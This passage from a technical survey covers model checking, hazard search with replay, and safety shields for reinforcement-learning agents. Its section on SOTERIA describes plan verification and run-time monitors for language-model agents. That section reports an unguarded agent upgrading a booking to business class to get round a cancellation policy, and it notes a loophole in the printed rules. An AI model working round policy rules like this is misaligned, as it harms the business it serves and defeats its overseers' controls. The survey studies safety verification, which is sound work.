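The same approach works if the policy is a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each reachable state in words, prompts the model for an action and passes the resulting transitions to Storm. The restriction to memoryless policies matters because if the agent's choice also depends on the conversation so far, the conversation becomes part of the state, and the number of states grows very quickly.

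This table is impossible with continuous states, so the checker has only the loose bounds that Marzari and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues found the leading network verifiers of 2019 ineffective for controllers with complex dynamics and no time limit. They instead verify a simpler program that imitates the network, but they warn that the proof does not apply to the network itself, which may behave differently. Their system must therefore monitor the network while it runs.

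The check has to run again after any retraining. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports experiments in which Python code rebuilt the Markov chain and called PRISM every 10,000 training steps.

A checker that considers every permitted action doesn't need to analyze the network, but both track programs fail this stricter test. In the defective program, the robot can walk from cell 4 into the drop, so the checker returns the trace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An engineer might then forbid "right" in cell 4, which makes the defective program pass for every possible agent. The certificate is still false, because the real robot slips from cell 3.

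*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same kind of test to several agents, each with a shield. In the instance tested, PRISM computed an upper bound of 0.000000 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, without assuming particular policies for the agents.

### Too many states, or infinitely many

Ten robots on separate copies of the track have 6¹⁰ joint states, about 60 million. If each robot has three actions, there are 18¹⁰ combinations of state and joint action, about 3.6 trillion. The program is hardly longer than before, so its length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check.

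Checking takes less work when it leaves out what the property doesn't depend on. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies*, Storm stops exploring from any state where the requirement is already settled. Engineers can also drop variables that don't affect safety, which makes shields practical for larger problems, according to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The risk is that they drop a variable that matters. For example, removing "ice" from the track as a cosmetic detail would recreate the defective program.

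Unbounded data keeps enumeration from finishing, but it is less of a problem for some of the other methods. Suppose the track program also counts the robot's steps. PRISM would normally require a limit on the counter, but bounded model checking still works for any fixed *k*. The invariant "the cell is at most 4" doesn't involve the counter, so its proof still holds for all time without change.

### Errors in translation

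Every method that doesn't run the Python directly relies on a translation, which can change the program's meaning. One trap is the order of updates. Suppose a version of the sprint program raises the debt before it calculates the new bugs:

```python
debt = debt + 1
bugs = bugs + debt // 4
```

Python executes the lines in order, so a debt of 3 becomes 4 and produces a bug. A PRISM command applies all its updates at once, using the old values. A line-by-line translation into a single command would therefore compute a quarter of 3, round down to 0 and add no bug. Both versions look right to a casual reader. Differences in integer arithmetic cause similar errors. A translation into 32-bit integers wraps around at large values, and Python rounds −7 // 4 down to −2, while C truncates −7 / 4 to −1.

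*IRONPROOF* (2026) measures such errors in translations from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. It uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the two versions disagree. For translations by a language model alone, Z3 confirmed 38 errors: 21 in initial values or counters, 10 in conditions and 7 in arithmetic or types. The check could not settle another 28 translations, either because Z3 ran out of time or because the code used Python features that the encoder doesn't support. On a subset of 94 independently written programs, 30 had confirmed errors and 24 were unverifiable. These rates may not transfer to world models, because COBOL has difficulties of its own. But wrong starting values, counters and conditions in a world model would change which states are reachable.

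Starting from plain language is harder still, because there is no source program to compare against. Ramani and colleagues had language models translate written plans into NuSMV models, together with a formula for each plan's goal. GPT-4o produced output that NuSMV could not process in 34.6% of cases, and GPT-5 in 6.9%. Leaving those cases out, GPT-5 with the model checker classified 95.9% of plans correctly as valid or invalid, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5 without it. Using the model checker therefore lowered accuracy on this benchmark, presumably because of translation errors, and the team reports that some NuSMV models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. A survey of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL, a language for planning problems,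 had the right meaning. The survey also rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain, so these percentages are better read as a sign that mistranslation is a risk than as an estimate of how often it happens.

If a translation adds a danger that the Python program doesn't have, the checker returns a trace, and an engineer can run it through the original code to see that the danger doesn't occur. If the translation removes a danger, the checker returns "safe", and there is no trace to run. Sending error messages and counterexamples back to the language model, as in *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026), therefore helps much more with translations that break or raise false alarms than with those that miss a danger. That paper acknowledges that a language model's output carries no formal guarantee by itself.

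Fixed translation rules are easier to trust because a team can check them once and reuse them for every program. *PastaLean* (2026) uses such rules to translate Python into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) lists limited coverage of Python among the unresolved barriers to wider use of its verifier. Another option is to generate the checker's model from the environment's definition, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for grid worlds. For a small finite program, the simplest option is to enumerate its states without translating it.

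### Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent that books flights or edits files acts through software tools, so a description of what each tool requires and returns can serve as a partial world model. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against such descriptions before the agent calls any tool.

Each tool has a contract with a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. Separate policy rules govern sequences of calls. For example, before cancelling a reservation, an airline's agent must check that the passenger hasn't already flown.

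A language model writes the plan as a graph of steps, tool calls and conditions. At each step *s*, the verifier maintains a formula Σ(*s*) that covers everything that could be true at that point, and it adds the postcondition after each call. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* under condition *g*, then Dafny, an automatic program verifier, has to prove:

```
Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v)
```

The encoding also keeps a log of calls, and Dafny checks the policy rules against this log wherever the plan can end. One example plan looks up a reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks for flown flights. The planner gets the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. Plans cannot contain loops, so Dafny can work through every step in order without having to find a loop invariant.

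A language model drafts the contracts and policy rules from the written policy and the tool definitions. The researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 policy rules in total. While auditing the results, the researchers still had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

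The evaluation covered 207 tasks in airline service, retail and general tool use, with four language models. Soteria had no rule violations on any task, while the best alternative reached 93% of tasks without a violation on any benchmark. Most of this result comes from a second component, a monitor that checks every call at run time and blocks it if it would break a rule. The airline tasks show the contribution of each part:

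| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| The same with the run-time monitor | 0 | 0 |

Plan verification left most violations in place because the agent doesn't have to follow the plan, and some plans never passed. The perfect score is less surprising because the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation uses to count violations. The score is evidence that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture the airline's policy.

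In one of the paper's examples, an agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit. The two cancellation rules printed in the paper seem to allow the same workaround if the agent also checks for flown flights and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade. The new lookup would show a business-class ticket, which one of the rules accepts.

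Soteria also completed more tasks without violations than the alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 88% of airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The advantage was less clear in an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% over five runs and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

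He et al. state that their proofs assume the contracts accurately describe the tools. If a tool returns a result that violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the run because the plan's proof no longer applies. This precaution is sensible, but it takes effect only after the tool has acted.

### Model checking of synthesized world models so far

No published study appears to have used a model checker to check safety properties of a world program that a language model wrote for a reinforcement-learning agent. Language models write world programs, and the model checker Storm checks neural policies, but these are separate lines of work. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies*, the language model writes the policy and is given the environment's PRISM model. *VeriPlan* (2025) uses PRISM to check plans written by a language model, but it does not synthesize a program of the environment either.

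*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to checking safety properties. Five language models wrote world models for short games and other situations, and one of the tests checks every reachable pair of state and action for broken code and inconsistent definitions, but not for routes to unsafe states. On nine games with a handwritten reference, 134 of 135 generated models passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two models can divide the same situation into states differently. The comparison also stops after three transitions, so it would find no difference between the two track programs, which first differ on the fourth.

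*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes the full combination as a research programme. A language model would write PRISM programs as world models from an agent's observations, Storm would check them, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise them. The agent would then act and gather more observations, and the process would repeat. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's output as a reward for training the language model. On the track, that reward alone would favour the defective program, because it passes under the robot's policy while the correct program produces a counterexample. Training would also have to reward agreement with observed transitions, and the observations would have to include a robot slipping on the ice.

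## Searching the program for dangerous states and confirming them

When a program has too many states for a full proof, an engineer can still search it for unsafe ones. A single path to an unsafe state shows that the program violates the safety property, and finding one may take far less work than a proof. The path is only a prediction about the real environment, so someone then has to test it there or in a trusted copy.

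### Forward, backward and guided search

The function `check` enumerates reachable states by *breadth-first search*. It visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. The path to the first unsafe state it finds is therefore a shortest path to any unsafe state, which makes it easy to read and quick to replay.

Breadth-first search can use a lot of memory. Suppose the ten robots on separate tracks all start in cell 0, and a state is unsafe if any robot is in the drop. The nearest accident in the defective program is five steps away. Before reaching it, the search visits all 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) states in which every robot is in cells 0 to 4. Dong and colleagues ran into a similar limit with PoE-World, an earlier system that plans by breadth-first search through a synthesized Atari model. Its planner did not finish an episode of Montezuma's Revenge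 within the time budget, which the paper gives as one hour in one place and eight hours in another. The planner was searching for progress in the game, but the number of states would grow the same way in a search for hazards.

A *backward search* starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats. On the correct track, the set starts with cell 5, then gains cells 3 and 4, then 2, then 1, and reaches the starting cell in the fourth round. Python functions only run forwards, so the engineer must first tabulate the transitions or use a solver to find which states and actions lead into the set. The method works best when few states are unsafe. With ten robots, about 51 million of the 60 million states are unsafe, and listing them would take longer than searching forwards.

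A *guided search* rewards a planner or a reinforcement-learning agent for reaching a dangerous state or getting closer to one. If the reward is the highest cell number that any of the ten robots has reached, the planner can go straight to the drop in five steps. However, the reward has to suit the hazard. If the ice formed only after a robot had returned to cell 0, the same reward would steer the search away from the accident.

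The three methods support different conclusions when they find nothing:

| Search | If it covers every relevant state | If the budget runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | No unsafe state is reachable in the program | The program has no route to danger within the last completed depth |
| Backward | No starting state leads to danger in the program | No starting state is within the completed number of steps of danger |
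| Guided | Rarely happens | The routes it tried were safe in the program |

A breadth-first search that stops early after completing depth *k* gives the same guarantee as a bounded model check of *k* steps, but a guided search that stops early gives no guarantee about the routes it did not try.

### Replaying a trace

To replay a trace, a tester puts the true environment into the trace's first state, applies the actions in order, and compares each new state with the program's prediction:

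```python
def replay(env, start, trace, unsafe):
    state, mismatch = env.reset(start), None
    for i, (action, predicted) in enumerate(trace, 1):
        state = env.step(action)
        if mismatch is None and state != predicted:
            mismatch = i                    # first wrong prediction
        if unsafe(state):
            return "confirmed", i, mismatch
    return "spurious", None, mismatch
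```

On the track with all actions allowed, breadth-first search through the defective program returns five moves right. The replay goes differently:

| Moves right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True track | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |

The robot falls on the fourth move, and `replay` returns `("confirmed", 4, 4)`. This confirms that moving right can take the robot into the drop. It also shows that the program's fourth prediction was wrong, which exposes the missing rule about ice. The accident differs slightly from the one the program predicted, because the robot never takes the fifth move. No sequence of moves from cell 0 reaches cell 4 on the true track.

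A replay needs to restore the starting state. Atari emulators can save and reload snapshots, so Dong and colleagues run the synthesized program and the emulator from the same snapshot. They hold each candidate action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing) and check whether the player ends up in exactly the same position in both. Their system records progress in the game only after the emulator has confirmed it. It makes sense to require the same confirmation before recording a hazard.

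Dangerous states are harder to confirm on physical systems. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) notes that real-world testing without endangering the robot or people can be very difficult or infeasible. For the track robot, testers might use a contained copy of the track that replaces the drop with a padded step, as long as it keeps the ice. A trusted simulator avoids physical damage, but it confirms the hazard only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Testers using real equipment may also want to stop at the first mismatch with the program's predictions, because any later actions would be applied in a state the program did not predict.

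Randomness makes a single replay inconclusive. If an agent slips on ice in one crossing out of ten, the tester needs 29 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip.

### Confirmed, spurious and missing hazards

A hazard that the program predicts is *confirmed* if the replay produces an unsafe state and *spurious* if the true environment stays safe. Suppose a language model misreads the description and adds ice to cell 2 as well as cell 3. The search then returns a trace of three moves right, but on replay the robot arrives safely in cell 3. After the engineer corrects the rule for cell 2, a new search returns a trace of four moves, and the replay confirms the hazard. In a deterministic environment with a fully visible state, a spurious trace always contains at least one wrong prediction, so the engineer can use it to find where to start the repair.

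A *missing* hazard exists in the true environment but not in the program, so search cannot produce a trace of it to replay. The fall on the track revealed the ice only because the replayed route to a different hazard happened to cross cell 3. If "right" had been forbidden in cell 4, the search would have returned no trace, and the ice would have gone undetected.

Language models err both by adding structure to a world model and by leaving it out. Djaffal and colleagues found that on games with known rules, the generated models mostly added structure. Of the 107 valid models that differed from the reference, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models included only 21% to 38% of the expected structure. The team did not count hazards, and an extra state need not be dangerous. Still, the pattern suggests that replay will help most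 where the rules are already clear and least where a situation is only loosely described.

Both errors also appear in neural simulators. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural simulators of a four-legged robot and then tested them in a hand-built physics simulator. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, so a search of the neural simulators for accidents would have found almost none, but the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. The neural simulators had been trained on a recording that contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls.

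Another neural simulator, which Singh trained on 6 million transitions, made the opposite error by predicting too many falls. A policy that walks well in the physics simulator fell in 39% of the neural simulator's episodes, or 27% in a separate run of the test. Replaying these episodes in the physics simulator would expose the false alarms. Singh did not use a real robot, so the physics simulator might also be wrong about some falls.

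The same problem arises with robots that handle objects. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares how policies fail in seven world models with how they fail in simulated and real manipulation tasks, and reports substantial gaps. It warns that a model which misrepresents failures can make a policy look ready for deployment when a small change to the scene would make it fail.

### Black-box checking

Finding missing hazards requires tests that don't start from the model's own predictions of danger. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, combine such tests with model checking in a loop for systems whose internal structure is unknown:

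1. A learning algorithm sends sequences of inputs to the system and builds a finite model from the responses.
2. A model checker looks for a violation in the model.
3. If it finds one, the tester replays the trace on the system. If the violation really occurs, the loop ends. Otherwise the learning algorithm uses the trace to correct the model, and the loop returns to step 2.
4. If the model checker finds no violation, a *conformance test* looks for an input sequence on which the model and the system differ. Any difference leads to another correction and another check.

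Step 4 can reveal a hazard that is missing from the model, because it tests behaviour that is harmless according to the model. If the conformance test finds no difference between the model and the system, the loop reports that the system has the property.

That report is a proof only under strong assumptions. The system must be deterministic, and the tester must be able to reset it. The tester must also know the system's possible inputs and an upper bound *n* on its number of states. Without such a bound, a longer test could always reveal an accident that earlier tests missed.

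Even with a bound *n* on the number of states, the loop can take a very long time. Peled and colleagues illustrate this with a "combination lock", a system that fails only after one exact sequence of *n* − 1 inputs and returns to the start after any wrong input. With *p* possible inputs there are *p*ⁿ⁻¹ sequences, and a tester who skips one cannot rule out a lock that fails on it. If the system actually has *l* states, the conformance test takes time proportional to *l*³*p*ⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹ in the worst case. On a system with three inputs, a bound that is ten states too high therefore multiplies this time by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Such locks are extreme cases, and for almost all randomly generated systems the loop finds an existing error after a test whose length grows only polynomially.

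A bound that is too low is worse, because it makes the guarantee false. On the version of the track where the ice slips only on the third crossing, a tester who sees six cells might set *n* to 6 without accounting for the number of crossings. The shortest route to the accident takes eight moves, and the conformance test could easily stop before trying it. If no bound is available, Peled and colleagues suggest running the loop for as long as resources allow. Any error it finds is real, but if it finds none, either the system is correct, or its size and its shortest counterexample both exceed a limit that depends on how long the test ran.

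In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) say that a bound on the number of states is typically unrealistic, and they evaluate the method as a way to find bugs quickly. They used 77 models of real network protocols and controllers, with 310 known violations of safety properties. Their version also monitors every query for violations. Over 50 random repetitions, it found 304 of the violations at least once and an average of 278 per repetition.

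The main saving came from checking each intermediate model instead of waiting for a complete one. For 118 violations in systems that the learner could model completely, black-box checking needed 4,047 queries on average, compared with 251,733 for learning the whole model first. For properties that held, it used an average of 92% as many queries, because it still had to learn the full model. The researchers ended each run as soon as the learned model matched the system, which they could tell only because they already had the correct model. A tester with a real black box would have to keep testing or choose an arbitrary stopping point.

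A language model could replace the learning algorithm in step 1 and write the world model as a program. If the program is finite and deterministic, a complete conformance test proves that it matches the system, regardless of who wrote it. But the loop might never finish, because a language model may break one transition while fixing another. The learning algorithm that Peled and colleagues use avoids this by producing steadily larger models until one matches the system. To handle chance events, *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) learns a Markov decision process instead of a deterministic model.

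### Measured searches for failures of reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have searched for such failures with classifiers, with video models and in the environment itself, but no published study appears to measure how many would be found by searching a synthesized program. Existing results show that the choice of test cases matters a great deal. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found that random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computation as the agent's training did. By learning what causes failures from weaker, related agents, which fail more often, they found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours rather than days.

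In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) train a classifier on the agent's training episodes to predict whether the agent will fail. In a parking task, each example lists the car's position and heading, the occupied spaces, the target space and whether the agent failed. Their tool, Indago, alters these settings to raise the predicted chance of failure, then runs the trained agent only on the settings where that chance is highest. Across parking, humanoid walking and self-driving tasks, it found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. Indago counts a failure only after running the agent, so a false alarm from the classifier only wastes a run. However, it may miss failures that the classifier rates as unlikely.

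A search can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In a case study of a mobile robot, *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained agents to cause collisions. One variant caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 test configurations, and the other did so in 19. There were up to nine types of collision, and the trained agents mainly found more examples of each type, not necessarily more types, than random sampling did. An engineer who wants a varied list of hazards may therefore need to change the agents' reward after each discovery.

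A search can also supply starting points for tests. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows one route through the environment as far as possible, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. It records the *boundary states*, which are close to danger, and then places the trained agent near them to see whether it avoids the accident. On the track, cell 3 would be a boundary state. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that this method relies on finding a route that solves the task and also contains boundary states leading to every unsafe state. The tests may miss a hazard away from that route.

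*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* comes closest to the full sequence of search and replay. The researchers edited possible dangers into scenes and used a video model to predict what a robot policy would do. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the model predicted that the gripper would touch a person's hand. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, they observed the unsafe behaviours that the model had predicted. They replayed only scenes in which the model had predicted danger, so the replays could not show how many unsafe behaviours it had missed.

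## Building a shield from a finite model

A shield restricts an agent's actions to stop it from causing accidents, whereas searching a program for dangerous states only shows an engineer which accidents are possible. For a finite model, a short algorithm can compute the shield from the transitions and the set of unsafe states, without using the agent's policy or reward.

### Computing the safe region

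The algorithm starts with the set of all states that are not unsafe. It then removes each state in which every action has at least one possible outcome outside the set, because the agent can't guarantee staying in the set from there. Each removal can leave another state without an action that is sure to stay in the set, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the safe region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

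```python
def safe_region(states, actions, outcomes, unsafe):
    region = {s for s in states if not unsafe(s)}
    while True:
        lost = {s for s in region
                if not any(outcomes(s, a) <= region for a in actions)}
        if not lost:
            return region
        region -= lost

def allowed(s, actions, outcomes, region):
    return [a for a in actions if outcomes(s, a) <= region]
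```

The function `outcomes` returns the set of next states that are possible in the model, and `<=` tests whether one set lies inside another. On the track, each set of outcomes contains just one cell, the result of `step`. Cells 0 to 4 all survive the first round because the robot can wait in any of them, so the algorithm stops at once. The two track programs give these shields:

| Cell | Shield from the correct program | Shield from the defective program |
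|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | left, right, wait | left, right, wait |
| 3 | left, wait | left, right, wait |
| 4 | left, wait | left, wait |

The defective program's shield has no effect on the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", because the policy never chooses "right" in cell 4. The shield permits the move from cell 3, and the robot falls.

To see why the algorithm has to repeat its check, suppose cells 3 and 4 were on a slope so steep that the robot slid one cell to the right whatever it did. The first round would remove cell 4, where every action ends in the drop. The second would remove cell 3, where every action leads to cell 4. Cell 2 would stay, because the robot can wait there, but the shield would have to block "right" in cell 2 even though cell 3 is not itself an unsafe state.

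Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always finishes on a finite model. In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the agent in the safe region, so a shielded agent that starts there always has an allowed action and never leaves. From a removed state, an unlucky sequence of outcomes can cause an accident whatever the agent does. If the starting state was removed, no shield can guarantee safety.

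Alshiekh and colleagues describe the computation as a game in which the environment chooses the outcomes and tries to cause an accident. In one example, the agent controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. The designers need to know only these limits, not the exact flow at each moment or the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to reduce.

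Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation in any environment the model covers, and blocks no more actions than necessary. Which actions it must block depends on the model. If the real inflow were always exactly 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, but the shield blocks it because the model allows an inflow of 2 litres per second.

The proof doesn't cover an environment that departs from the model. In the game, the agent wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield then allows every action. This convention is fine for the proof, but it seems a poor default for a synthesized model, which may well be wrong somewhere. An engineer could instead make the shield stop the agent after the first transition the model rules out.

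### Filtering the action list or replacing an action

A pre-shield filters the list of available actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a list that changes from state to state. A post-shield replaces unsafe choices, so it works with any learning algorithm and with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

On the track, a post-shield built from the correct program could replace "right" in cell 3 with "wait". The robot would then stay safely in cell 3 forever, but it would never inspect the edge. A pre-shield would not help, because this fixed policy specifies no other action when "right" is missing from the list.

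The designers of a post-shield must decide which action to substitute. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The shield chooses a different action only if every action on the list is unsafe.

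Replacing actions also affects what the agent learns. If the agent proposes "right" and the shield executes "wait", the training algorithm can either punish "right" or credit it with the reward that "wait" earned. If it credits "right", the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even if the algorithm punishes them. The post-shield must therefore stay in place after training.

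One experiment compared these options on a 15 × 9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals found the best path. The algorithm had an exact model of the grid, so these results show how well shields work when the model is right. In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

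### Risk per action and total risk

If the ice makes the robot slide only one time in ten, moving right from cell 3 has two possible outcomes, cells 4 and 5. The safe-region algorithm ignores how likely they are, so it still blocks the move. A robot that has to reach cell 4 can do so only if its designers accept some risk.

One approach is to set a limit for each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* defines the risk of an action as the probability of an accident if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible:

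```
risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s') · β(s')        (sum over s')
```

Here β(s′) is the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from s′. It is 1 in the drop and 0 in the other cells, because the robot can wait there. Moving right from cell 3 therefore has a risk of 0.1, and moving right from cell 4 has a risk of 1. A limit of 0.2 permits the first move and blocks the second. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk.

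The limit applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate. The robot that patrols between cells 3 and 4 stays within the limit at every crossing, even though it has a 65% chance of falling within ten crossings. The definition assumes the robot will be careful after each crossing, but the robot goes back and crosses again. A stricter limit only makes the risk accumulate more slowly. With a limit of 0.01, a hundred actions at the limit lead to an accident 63% of the time.

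Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total instead. Their shield adds a risk budget *b* to the state, which starts at the total accident probability *p* that the designers accept. Whenever the agent picks an action, it also assigns a new budget b(s′) to each possible next state, under two conditions:

```
Σ P(s, a, s') · b(s')  ≤  b
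b(s')  ≥  β(s')            for every possible next state s'
```

The first condition means that the new budgets, weighted by their probabilities, can't exceed the current one. The second gives every state a budget at least as large as its unavoidable risk, so the drop always needs a budget of 1.

Suppose the track robot starts with a budget of 0.2. Its first crossing uses 0.1 × 1 for the possible fall, which leaves at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, for cell 4. The robot can go back to cell 3 and cross again, but the second crossing leaves only about 0.012. A third crossing would need at least 0.1, so the shield blocks it. The two crossings together have a 19% chance of an accident. But the shield permits random mixtures of actions, so the robot could use up the remaining budget by crossing a third time with a probability of about 12%, which would bring the total chance of an accident to 20%.

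Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent whose choices depend only on its current state and budget reaches an unsafe state with probability at most *p*. This bound holds for each episode from the starting state, so accidents can still add up over training. In one of their test environments, the agent trained for 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, or at least 333 episodes. With a limit of 1% per episode, the guarantee would allow an average of three or more accidents during training.

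The tests used environments with 81 to more than 100,000 states, and limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially on two grids where the direct route to the goal led through lava. In the largest environment, a game similar to Pac-Man, the safety model stayed manageable because it left out the coins, which affect the score but not whether the ghost catches the player.

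The proof assumes that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known. If the real robot slid three times in ten but the program used a probability of one in ten, the same budget would still permit two crossings, with a 51% chance of a fall. If the program left out the ice, crossings would use none of the budget and the shield would permit any number of them.

### A tool that generates the model and the shield

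Tempest, which extends the model checker Storm, generates probabilistic shields from the command line. Until recently, adding one of these shields to a training script meant writing the environment in PRISM's language and connecting the table Tempest produced to the script. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* presents TempestPy, a Python library that removes most of this work, and MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments with slippery tiles and moving opponents.

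For a MiniGridSafe environment, one call generates a PRISM model from the environment's definition, so the two agree unless the translator has a bug. A second step computes the risk of every action in every state, and a wrapper then restricts the agent's choices during training. If an opponent moves around the grid, the tool assumes it will make the worst possible moves for the agent.

Pranger and Könighofer, who built the tool, tested it on a grid with a path beside lava, where the robot slipped north or south with probability 0.1. They trained two agents with shields, using per-action limits of 0.01 and 0.001, and one without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training. On a second grid, an opponent patrolled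 the route to the goal. The shielded agent soon avoided the opponent reliably, while the unshielded agent was still running into it at the end of training.

The true environment in these results was a program that the tool could translate, so they don't test a model that could be wrong. With a synthesized model, the same translation would guarantee only that the PRISM file agrees with the synthesized program. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user also has to write a function that converts the agent's observations into PRISM variables. If that function returned cell 2 when the robot was in cell 3, even a shield computed from the correct track program would let the robot move right.

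Size is another limitation. The tool lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Learning the whole model from the agent's experience

When no model is available, an algorithm can learn one from the agent's own experience. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a shield that allows every action. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes, a learning algorithm builds a Markov decision process from all the recorded runs, and Tempest computes a new shield from it. The agent continues training with this shield, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

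The learning algorithm, IOAlergia, arranges the runs in a tree where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if what happened after them was statistically similar, and converts the transition counts into probabilities. The only observations it uses are those the researchers consider relevant to safety. In their grids, these are the type of ground under the agent and the directions of any neighbouring pits.

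An action passes the shield if its chance of avoiding a pit for the next two steps is at least 95% of the best available chance. On the track with one-in-ten ice, moving right from cell 3 would fail, because its chance is 0.9 while the chance for waiting is 1. Because the test is relative, at least one action always passes. But when every action is dangerous, the shield still permits the safest one and any that are nearly as safe.

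Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grids, in three designs of eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. The benefit depended heavily on the design:

- In the "zigzag" grids, where the direct route passes close to pits, the shield made little difference in the three smallest versions. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes.
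- In the "walls" grids, the shield again helped only in the larger versions. In the largest, shielded agents reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents remained unreliable after 30,000.
- In the "slippery shortcuts" grids, the shield hardly affected either rewards or accidents, probably because the pits were further from the best routes.

Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others, so the method reduces accidents but does not eliminate them.

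During training, the learned model treats actions that the agent has never tried as harmless, because blocking them would stop the agent from exploring. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming that untried actions lead to an accident. On the track, this would protect a robot that had never moved right from cell 3. The defective program lacks this protection because it returns a prediction for every cell and action without marking the ones that nobody has observed.

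An engineer could add this rule to a synthesized program by recording observed transitions and blocking the rest. The shield would then not use the program's predictions about new situations, which are a large part of the program's value. The rule also depends on what the agent observes. If the observations didn't include ice, the learning algorithm might merge cells 2 and 3 and treat safe moves from cell 2 as evidence about cell 3.

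### Learning only the probabilities

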